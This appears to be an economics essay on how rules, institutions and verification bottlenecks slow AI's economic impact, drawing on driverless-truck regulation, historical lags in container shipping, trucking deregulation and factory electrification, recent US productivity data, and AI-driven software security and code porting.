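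AI could also speed up the review itself by checking a building's plans against the rules within minutes. But objectors can use AI too. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams as saying that GPT-4 could write a 1,000-page objection to a planning application in five minutes, and that someone then has to respond. Review still gets faster if the law lets software answer routine points, but it could get slower if an official has to answer each one.

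The economist Matt Clancy sees the same difficulty in invention. Suppose an invention takes ten steps of one month each, such as reading earlier work, getting approval from an ethics board and running the experiment. If AI makes nine steps instant, an invention takes one month instead of ten. But this gain happens only once, because better AI would not shorten the remaining step. Clancy concludes that unless machines can do everything, "we get no acceleration at all".

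Each step may be only a small obstacle, so the steps are easy to overlook and hard to remove all at once. A new laboratory designed around AI and robots could remove several of them, for example by running its own equipment all night. But it would still have to apply to ethics boards, wait for suppliers and follow patent law. In general, new firms can avoid the procedures of old firms but are still bound by the law and the procedures of the firms they deal with.

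### Does AI have to wait for its users?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the four stages they describe: researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and customs change to support them. Earlier stages depend on lessons from later ones. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human after only three hours of practice against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn much of its job on real roads.

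Part of their evidence is an August 2024 study, which found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a lot since. Their doubts about AI's value in real software work also look much weaker now that AI can complete about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks. Their argument about safety does not depend on those doubts. They expect law, liability, customers and fear of a backlash to limit how fast firms hand dangerous work over to AI, and they approve of those limits.

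Second Thoughts replies that AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs without firms having to reorganise first. It adds that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could out-compete cautious rivals and force them to follow.

That second reply works best when the firm taking the risk is also the one harmed if it fails. A marketing agency whose AI writes a bad advertisement loses a client, but a carrier whose untested truck crashes may kill people in other cars. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on broker liability, the broker that booked the truck may also face a lawsuit. These risks give rivals less reason to copy the boldest firm, and insurers and customers may prefer one that moves more slowly.

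### How the rules for driverless vehicles have changed

Driverless transport is a good test of these arguments because developers already sell it and regulators have changed their minds about it several times in two years.

By mid-2023 Aurora and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. FMCSA, the federal truck safety regulator, refused in December 2024. According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, the beacons were only at the front, so a driver coming up behind might see the trailer before the lights, and the companies' evidence on this was inconclusive. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a renewable three-month waiver, with terms set out in FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025). Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking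 Driverless Trucks* (2025) called the triangle rule a de facto ban. That is a little too strong, since Aurora had started driverless service in Texas five months before the waiver.

Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. According to Truck Driver News, its 34 trucks fitted with the beacons had driven more than 500,000 miles, but the beacons had been on for only about ten hours. No company had reported a crash under the waiver, though ten hours is far too short to show much about rare collisions. One objector, quoted on the trucking site CDLLife, pointed out that triangles still work after a total electrical failure.

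FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. It meets part of that objection by requiring the beacons to have backup power (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). The beacons must also start flashing within five minutes of a stop, and the trucks may not carry hazardous goods. Other companies can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet the conditions.

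Changing this one narrow rule took more than three years. The change is also weak evidence that large gains lead regulators to change rules, because driverless trucks had brought little gain to anyone when FMCSA changed its mind. A new administration that wanted fewer obstacles explains the timing better. In September 2026 that administration published a strategy promising fewer barriers and the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. A later administration could be less friendly, and it might decide whether to renew the exemption in 2031.

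There is better evidence for competition between states. California barred driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and many California developers therefore tested their trucks in Texas (FreightWaves, *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*). California lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, a developer must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, and prepare a safety case, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

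At the mileage of an average dry van, 20 trucks could finish each phase in about three and a half months. The rest of the process may take longer. In August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test heavy trucks, days after the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union says the DMV skipped a legally required study of the economic effects (铅笔如有神助, 2026, *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批*, a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report). Even if the union loses, Texas will have had driverless freight for well over a year before California does.

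A driverless truck can cross several states only if each of them allows it. Fong (2026) points out in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that Waymo could start in one welcoming area, while truck developers have had to deal with competing authorities. California congressman Vince Fong has proposed a national framework that would override state laws on driverless trucks. According to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026), the proposal is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill that a senior Republican and a senior Democrat introduced in the House in May 2026. Congress was still considering the bill at the end of September.

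Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective steps, which evidently were not enough. Waymo now has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has not set a timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

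Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but California still ordered them off freeways because of a specific danger to road workers. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. Lenient states can put pressure on strict ones, but a strict state's findings can also slow a company down in other states. The order covered only freeways, so Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. California's April rules allow restrictions by location, speed, weather or fleet size, so regulators can respond to a problem without shutting down a whole service.

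### Five years late, or a fifth that never changes

Most of these examples are delays. A permanent limit has very different effects, although the two can look alike for years.

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year and AI could raise that to 10 percent. In the first of three cases, nothing limits this increase. In the second, institutions hold growth at 2 percent for five years and then stop limiting it entirely. In the third, AI immediately starts raising four-fifths of output by 10 percent a year, but the other fifth never changes. This case assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between the two parts, so the growing part can only partly replace the fixed part.

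| Year | Output with no obstacle | Five years late | A fifth never changes | Growth over the next year, third case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 17 | 12 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 117 | 80 | 4.8 | 0.3% |

The late economy stays 31 percent smaller than the unobstructed one but grows just as fast. It is only about four years behind because it still grew a little during the delay. The economy with the fixed fifth can never exceed five times its original size. At a σ of 0.3, it could not double, while at a σ of 1 it would keep growing at about 7.9 percent a year.

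For the first twelve years, the economy with the permanent limit is ahead of the late one. The speed of growth in the early 2030s would therefore not prove whether institutions cap growth.

The table also shows the best reason to expect rules to change, which is that the gain from removing the limit grows every year. If the fixed fifth caught up in year 10, output would rise by 32 percent. If it caught up in year 20, output would more than double, and in year 30 it would more than quadruple. It is hard to imagine a rule about warning triangles lasting forever as that gain grows. A permanent limit is easier to imagine for work that people want other people to do, since no reform would remove it unless their wishes changed.

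Delays can also repeat with each new generation of an AI system. Suppose each generation raises output by 20 percent, takes one year to develop and then needs four years of approval and trials. If developers can start the next generation while the last one is still waiting, output still grows by 20 percent a year after an initial four-year delay. If they need lessons from real use first, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a new generation arrives only every five years, and output grows by 3.7 percent a year. Slow approval then lowers the growth rate for as long as it stays slow, even without a permanent ban.

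### What the limits protect

Some of these limits are worth keeping. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that tried the tool on one ward first would have discovered these problems with much less harm to patients. Drug trials protect people in a similar way, but GDP hardly reflects their benefits because it doesn't count prevented harm.

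AI may let regulators keep the protection a rule provides without the delay it causes. The beacon exemption tries to do this by keeping the warning to other drivers without requiring a person on the roadside. California's April rules similarly require companies to clear their vehicles from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, which is easier for a fleet under software control than for hundreds of separate drivers.

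Other limits exist so that people can refuse a change or bargain over who gains from it. The dockworkers' job guarantees gave them a share of the benefit from new machines. Town hearings give neighbours a say over what a developer builds beside them. A national framework for driverless trucks would speed up deployment partly by taking away the states' say over it. AI can give residents more information about how a project would affect them, and may find a compromise they had not thought of. It might even predict how they would vote, but that would not mean they had agreed to the project.

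## How long did institutions take to adapt to earlier technologies?

AI agents are too new for anyone to know how long rules, contracts and customs will delay their economic effects. Older technologies faced similar delays, and economic historians have measured some of them. The shipping container is the closest parallel to the driverless truck, because it also sped up one part of a journey while the other parts stayed slow.

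### What the container could do in 1956

In the 1950s a cargo ship often spent two-thirds of its working time in port while dockworkers moved sacks, barrels and crates by hand. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, cite a 1964 estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs made up 49 percent of the bill, about twice the 24 percent for the ocean voyage.

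Malcom McLean, a trucking entrepreneur, wanted to load whole truck bodies onto ships with the goods still inside. On 26 April 1956, a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 of them onto an old tanker, the *Ideal-X*. Five days later, trucks were waiting for them in Houston (Levinson 2017). In *The Box* (2006), the historian Marc Levinson puts the cost of loading loose cargo that year at nearly $6 a ton. McLean's company calculated a cost of about 16 cents a ton for the *Ideal-X*.

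The first crane built for containers started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, more than 40 times the rate of an average gang of dockworkers. The technology worked almost from the start but took another seven years to reach the Atlantic trade.

### What had to change around the box

US regulators kept trucking and shipping apart, so McLean had to give up his trucking company to run a shipping line. His first container ships carried 35-foot boxes, the longest allowed on US highways, while other lines chose much smaller ones. A port or railway that bought equipment for one size might not be able to handle the next customer's boxes.

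In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board set standard container lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and limited its shipbuilding subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Organization for Standardization adopted those lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller sizes that Europeans wanted, and agreed on strength and lifting standards in 1965. Leasing companies then had a reason to buy large numbers of containers, which shippers could rent instead of owning their own.

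Dockworkers had the most to lose, and their union on the US West Coast agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanise in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. In the mid-1960s, New York employers similarly guaranteed dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a year in return for smaller gangs. In 1969 the East Coast union also won the right to pack and unpack many of the containers going to or from places within 50 miles of a port. The Supreme Court was still ruling on that contract provision in 1985.

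Some old ports never adapted. New York and London hesitated to spend public money on container shipping while it was unproven, so shipping lines installed their own cranes at smaller ports. Newark and Oakland then took business from New York and San Francisco, and Tilbury and Felixstowe took it from London and Liverpool. Levinson writes in *The Box That Shrank the World* that the container destroyed port economies from Liverpool to Brooklyn. Shipping lines could avoid a port that was slow to adapt by using another nearby, sometimes just across the harbour, but a driverless truck has to deliver its load to a specific receiver.

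Inland transport changed at different speeds. European railways founded a joint container company in 1967. American railroads could not freely negotiate contract rates with shippers until the Staggers Rail Act of October 1980, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Delivering the Goods*.

International container services began in 1966, ten years after the *Ideal-X* sailed. By 1983, 122 of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied had container terminals at their ports or railways. Adoption within a country could be quick. Britain moved about 20 percent of its suitable cargo in containers in 1967 and about 80 percent in 1973.

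Productivity at European docks rose from 1.7 tons per dockworker per hour in 1965 to 30 tons by 1970–71. The journey from Europe to Australia fell from 70 days to 34, and ships on that route loaded at three European ports instead of eleven.

### How much trade did the container create?

World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990, but tariffs fell in those years too. To isolate the container's effect, Bernhofen and colleagues recorded the year in which each country first handled containers at a port or railway terminal. They then followed trade in about 500 groups of products between pairs of countries from 1962 to 1990. In simplified form, their equation is

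$$\Delta \ln x = \beta_1\,\Delta C + \beta_2\,(\Delta C \times P) + \text{controls}$$

Here $x$ is trade between two countries in one product group. $C$ switches from 0 to 1 once both countries have container terminals, and $P$ is 1 if the product fits in a container, according to a 1968 list by German engineers. The controls include trade agreements and anything that affected all of a country's trade, or all trade in a product, in a given period.

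The first coefficient, $\beta_1$, compares pairs of countries that had adopted containers with pairs that had not. Among 22 rich countries, the effects over 15 years add up to 2.595 in logarithms, which means trade rose by 1,240 percent ($e^{2.595} \approx 13.4$). For all 157 countries, the figure is 900 percent. By the same method, a free-trade agreement raised trade by 68 percent.

These figures are too large to attribute to containers alone. Countries may have built terminals because their trade was already growing quickly, and in the full sample trade was growing faster before containers arrived. The average also gives small and large trade flows equal weight. Half of the flows were worth less than $78,000, so a thirteenfold rise in a typical flow is weak evidence of how much total trade grew.

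The second coefficient, $\beta_2$, avoids much of this problem by comparing products that fit in containers with products that don't, in countries that had already adopted containers. The estimated gain is 17.4 percent among rich countries and 14.1 percent worldwide. When Bernhofen and colleagues dropped products that the 1968 list probably misclassified, the gain among rich countries rose to 85 percent over ten years. However, in that version, trade in the suitable products was already growing faster before containers arrived.

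The product comparison probably understates the container's effect, because new ports and rail links also helped goods that did not fit in containers. The true effect is therefore probably well above 17 percent and far below 1,240 percent. Among rich countries, trade in products suited to containers grew faster than trade in other products for about five years. After that, it stayed higher but grew no faster than trade in other products.

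Poorer countries gained less in later years, which Bernhofen and colleagues attribute partly to weak inland transport. Ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, when fuel was expensive, so the gain must have come largely from faster, safer and more reliable delivery.

### Trucking in 1980: new rules, old trucks

Trucking deregulation is a reverse case, in which the rules changed while trucks stayed the same. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) decided which goods a carrier could haul between states and on which routes. Econlib's *Trucking Deregulation* gives the example of a carrier with the right to run from Cleveland to Buffalo that bought another carrier's right to run from Buffalo to Pittsburgh. The carrier had to take freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, a trip of about 400 miles instead of 130. A trucker licensed to haul tiles to a city often had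 no right to bring anything back.

Carriers also set prices together through organisations called rate bureaus, which had immunity from antitrust law. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), few carriers departed from the published rates.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) began to loosen its trucking rules in the late 1970s, and the Motor Carrier Act of July 1980 removed most of the rest. The act covered only trips between states. Most states went on controlling routes, rates and services inside their borders for another 15 years, until Congress overrode them in 1995. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics article *Trucking Industry* (1998) describes how these state rules kept detours and empty return trips common within those states.

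Carriers responded much faster than the states did. The number of general freight carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 30,481 at the end of 1984, according to government figures in the Heritage Foundation paper *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*. The economist Thomas Gale Moore estimated that truckload rates fell by about 25 percent, after inflation, between 1977 and 1982.

Only part of that fall in rates came from higher productivity. Two recessions left carriers short of freight between 1980 and 1982, which would have pushed rates down anyway. Competition also shifted money to customers by cutting the pay of unionised drivers and the profits of established carriers. The rights that carriers had bought from one another became almost worthless. The clear productivity gains came from shorter routes and fuller trucks.

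Deregulation removed the legal reason for empty return trips but not the geographical one. In 2024, more than forty years later, trucks still ran empty for about a sixth of their miles.

The most ambitious claim is about logistics costs, which are what businesses spend on moving and storing goods. The Trucker, a trade publication, reports former senator Phil Gramm's argument that the 1980 act halved the cost of moving goods as a share of GDP. That share fell a great deal, but the act was only one of several causes. Railways were also deregulated in 1980, computers improved stock control, and the economy shifted towards services, which need little freight.

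Trucking reform probably doesn't explain the whole fall in logistics costs. Those costs usually include the cost of financing stock, so lower interest rates alone could explain a large part of the fall. Suppose a company keeps stock worth a quarter of its yearly sales. Financing that stock costs 3.75 percent of sales at an interest rate of 15 percent, but 1.25 percent at 5 percent. US short-term rates reached nearly 20 percent in 1981 and were below 4 percent by the early 1990s.

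### Electric motors in old factories

Electric motors began to drive factory machinery in 1883, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. At first many factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. This saved some energy, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Factories could save more on moving materials around the plant, which accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill.

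The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the big gains from factory electrification came only when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in lighter buildings that did not have to support heavy shafts. They could stop one department without stopping the whole plant. But few owners would tear down a serviceable factory for these advantages.

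David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that electric motors provided under 0.5 percent of the power in US factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. Their share passed one half only around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929.

Productivity gains came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

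Electricity was not the only possible cause of the growth of the 1920s. After the First World War the United States ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, relative to prices. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Power also became cheaper as state regulators replaced town governments and utilities built large regional networks. Studies that break down the growth attribute between a quarter and a half of it to electrification.

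Later research questions whether factories needed so long to learn. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, in counties near to and far from hydroelectric plants. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920 their output per worker, relative to the other industries, had grown about 10 percent more than it had elsewhere. The same data show long lags if one ignores location. They attribute the lags to electricity not yet being worth buying for most factories.

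Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used records of individual factories in North Carolina and found that those that electrified became more productive and raised average wages. Ignorance of the benefits is therefore unlikely to explain why others waited. Factories were more likely to electrify if they stood within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or belonged to a corporation, which could raise money more easily than a partnership. Factories with water power were slower to switch than those with steam, probably because their owners had already paid for dams and wheels. Even so, the share of the state's textile mills that used electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926.

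These findings weaken David's account but don't refute it. The 10 percent is a gap between industries, not the total gain from electricity, so new layouts may still have driven much of the 1920s surge. The surge may also have been limited to the United States. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, a study of factories in five countries, found no general boost from electric power, and the gains varied widely by country.

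### Comparing the lags

| | Container | Trucking rules | Factory electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in use | 1956 | Long before 1980 | 1883 |
| Main obstacles | Box sizes, ports, dock labour | Federal and state licences | Old buildings, finance, the power grid |
| Wait before wide use | 10 years to cross the Atlantic, 17 more to reach 122 countries | 45 years under federal rules, 15 more in many states | About 36 years to power half of US industry |
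| Speed once conditions were right | Six years in Britain | Two to five years | About 20 years in North Carolina's mills |
| What followed | Much more trade, size uncertain | Lower rates, partly at the expense of drivers and carriers | A decade of fast manufacturing growth in the US |

Most of the delay came before conditions were right for adoption. Adoption was then fairly quick, except where each owner had to rebuild or refinance a factory. A slow start is therefore poor evidence of how fast adoption will eventually be, and a country or region can adopt a technology decades earlier than average.

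### Would AI agents spread faster?

AI agents reach their users over existing networks, so they don't need new harbours or power lines to each customer, although AI companies do need data centres and electricity. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that limited access to cheap power was the main cause of delay, AI should spread much faster than electricity did. If David is right that the delay came from buildings and working methods, existing networks will help much less. Driverless trucks look more like David's case, because they need suitable yards, trailers and docks.

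AI could also help with the reorganisation itself. An agent could simulate hundreds of warehouse layouts before anyone moved a shelf, whereas a factory manager in 1905 had to work from drawings and experience. In 1967 the British government paid the consulting firm McKinsey to assess containers before it spent heavily on ports, and an agent could now draft such a study in hours. But better analysis would not have settled the bargain with the dockworkers or made it worthwhile to demolish an old factory with years of use left.

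Rapid improvement in AI could speed up adaptation or slow it down. A company that spends $1 million to reorganise around an AI system that saves it $600,000 a year recovers its investment in 20 months. If a better system makes the new arrangement obsolete after one year, the company loses $400,000, so it may prefer to wait. Container lines and ports invested heavily only after container sizes stopped changing. David similarly complained that constant upgrades to personal computers kept disrupting the routines that make people efficient.

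If Second Thoughts is right that AI can fit into existing jobs, though, firms have less reason to delay adopting it than they did with electric motors, which could not adapt to a badly arranged factory. AI's flexibility helps most in office work and least where the obstacle is a building or another party's refusal.

### What three successes can support

Historians study the container and the electric motor because both succeeded. A fair sample would include technologies whose institutions never adapted. Supporters once promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter, but it still supplies only a modest share of the world's electricity, partly because of public opposition and the cost of meeting safety rules. Studying only successes makes adaptation look more certain than it is. It also makes delays look shorter, because it leaves out those that have not ended.

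Selection does not bias every comparison towards optimism. Levinson describes how many studies throughout the 1960s assumed that existing trade would gradually move into containers, and failed to predict the huge growth in long-distance trade that followed. Forecasters who look only at today's freight could make the same mistake about driverless trucks.

The analogy between computers and electricity has had one real test. In 1990 David suggested that it was too early to be disappointed by computers, and US productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the decade. But it slowed again in the mid-2000s, and David had warned that the analogy could not predict the timing or size of any surge.

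Past lags vary too widely to predict when institutions will adapt to AI agents. Trucking responded within about five years in the 1980s, while factory electrification took about four decades. Both speeds are plausible for different parts of the economy. No earlier machine could take over most kinds of work at once, so these cases are weak evidence about explosive growth.

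## Has AI raised output yet, and where do its gains get stuck?

Building AI has already raised US output, because companies are spending heavily on data centres. The evidence that using AI has raised output is much weaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images). They did most of the analysis by June 2026, so it offers little evidence about agents released since then. They still expect large and lasting gains from AI, most of them yet to come.

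Even construction adds less to GDP than the amount spent on it, because much of the equipment is imported and GDP excludes imports. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

### Many users, few heavy users

In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to an estimate in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. Surveys of firms find lower rates, such as the 17 percent cited in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). One reason is that these surveys usually count all firms equally, regardless of size, and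 large firms are more likely to use AI.

Most firms that use AI have not changed how they work. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026), a Fortune commentary by the investor Ming Lu, cites a McKinsey survey in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one function. Only 21 percent of those had redesigned their workflows, and only 6 percent of all organisations surveyed reported that AI had changed their operating profit by more than 5 percent. That 6 percent were three times as likely as the others to have redesigned their work from end to end. This fits the history of factory electrification, but successful firms may also be better managed in general.

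### Why two productivity figures disagree

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, writes in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annualised rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. He contrasts this with an adjusted measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which grew by only 0.2 percent over the year.

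The figures Frey compares cover different periods. The 1.8 percent is what one quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year. Output per hour rose 2.5 percent over the full year, according to Fleming's *Q1 2026*. The like-for-like gap is therefore wider than Frey implies.

They also measure different things. Frey calls the adjusted figure labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series measures TFP. The adjusted figure leaves out gains from extra capital, from a more skilled workforce and from working people and machines harder. If everyone at a depot works faster during a busy month, they move more loads per hour, but the adjusted figure should not change.

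Output per hour has kept growing at about the same yearly rate since then, while the adjusted measure has started to fall. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualised 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate was 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the full year was 2.4 percent. The adjusted measure, which the San Francisco Fed has published only up to June, fell 0.4 percent over the year.

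According to the San Francisco Fed, output per hour in the business sector rose by about 2.0 percent in the year to June 2026. Extra capital and a more skilled workforce account for 0.9 points of that, and harder use of people and equipment accounts for 1.5, which leaves −0.4 points for changes in efficiency. American firms probably did not get worse at producing things, though. The 1.5 points is an estimate, because nobody can observe effort directly, and one year is a weak guide to the trend.

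Longer periods are more reliable. The first three rows below come from Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in adjusted TFP, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Year to mid-2026 | 2.0% | −0.4% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since 2022, but TFP growth has risen by only 0.2 points. AI is also unlikely to have started the speedup, which the research group EIG dates to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy.

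Comparisons between industries give mixed results. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity grows faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI use explains little of the national pickup in productivity growth, most of which comes from a few industries. Li finds that professional services now contribute more to growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, do not. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds a productivity gain from AI in its main model, but its results depend on modeling choices.

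### Does checking AI's work cancel the gain?

Frey expects the gains to stay modest because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. A spreadsheet could spread a bad input, but its arithmetic was reliable. AI produces drafts that can be wrong and still look right, so whoever is accountable for the result has to check them. Frey calls this burden the "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it.

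Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write a section of a filing. AI drafts it in one minute and the lawyer checks it in 25, which saves more than half the time. If the lawyer has to look up every citation again, and that takes 65 minutes, using AI wastes time. In either case, a faster AI could save at most a minute.

Studies of workers support part of this argument. The first and third rows below are Frey's examples, and Soto and colleagues cite the second.

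| Task | Sample | Gain on the task | Gain in finished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers, with AI suggesting replies | More than 5,000 support agents at one company | 14% more problems solved per hour | The same, because a solved problem is the finished product |
| Writing code with an AI assistant | Nearly 5,000 developers at three companies | 26% more coding tasks completed | Not measured |
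| Fixing and extending their own open-source projects | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks | Not measured separately | 19% more time per finished task |

Support agents can tell quickly whether a suggested reply solves the problem, and novices gained the most. The open-source developers lost time mainly to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They believed the tools had made them faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

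The second study found a gain in a middle step. Soto and colleagues note that a 10 percent improvement on one task need not raise a firm's output by 10 percent if other steps limit it. If developers spend a third of their week writing code, getting 26 percent more done per hour of coding frees about 7 percent of the week. Whether the firm ships more software then depends on reviews, testing and customer demand. Rinehart (2026) similarly testified to the US Senate that gains on tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in firms' productivity or workers' pay.

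These results are already old. The support assistant predates ChatGPT, and the developers used early-2025 tools, which could not complete the day-long tasks that AI now often finishes. More reliable AI needs less checking. Frey replies that mistakes by agents also do more damage, since wrongly moving money or deleting a database is worse than a chatbot writing a bad paragraph. He also worries that firms that hire fewer junior staff will eventually run out of people who can check the work.

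His comparison with earlier tools is less convincing, because computers rarely needed this kind of checking and still took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

### Thousands of flaws found, few fixed

Software security is a clear example of a gain that got stuck. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to the people who maintain open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger.

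The security firm VulnCheck has reviewed the ledger several times, and the table compares its September and November counts. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and most of the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The 4,866 comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

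| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months the number of reports waiting for a fix more than doubled, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

Part of the queue forms before maintainers see anything. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and that its "human capacity to validate" was the bottleneck. Its new service scans the code of projects that sign up. VulnCheck argues that this moves the checking to maintainers, and reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received.

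The ledger probably makes the overall programme look worse than it is, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without listing them there (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Both sides also have an interest in the result, since Anthropic sells the model and VulnCheck sells information about flaws. A long queue does not prove that fixing is too slow, because many of the reports may be duplicates or concern harmless flaws, which maintainers are right to leave until later.

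AI could also write the fixes in mid-2026, but not reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complex flaws under a range of conditions. Few patches closed every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six hard cases are little evidence about routine flaws, and newer models may do better, but for now a skilled engineer still has to check the patch.

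### Half a million lines in 11 days

Large software projects can also move very quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how his team ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising the AI.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To check them all in an eight-hour day, one person would have had to read 1.7 lines every second. The supervisor must have relied mostly on automatic checks, which suit a software port well because the new program should do exactly what the old one did.

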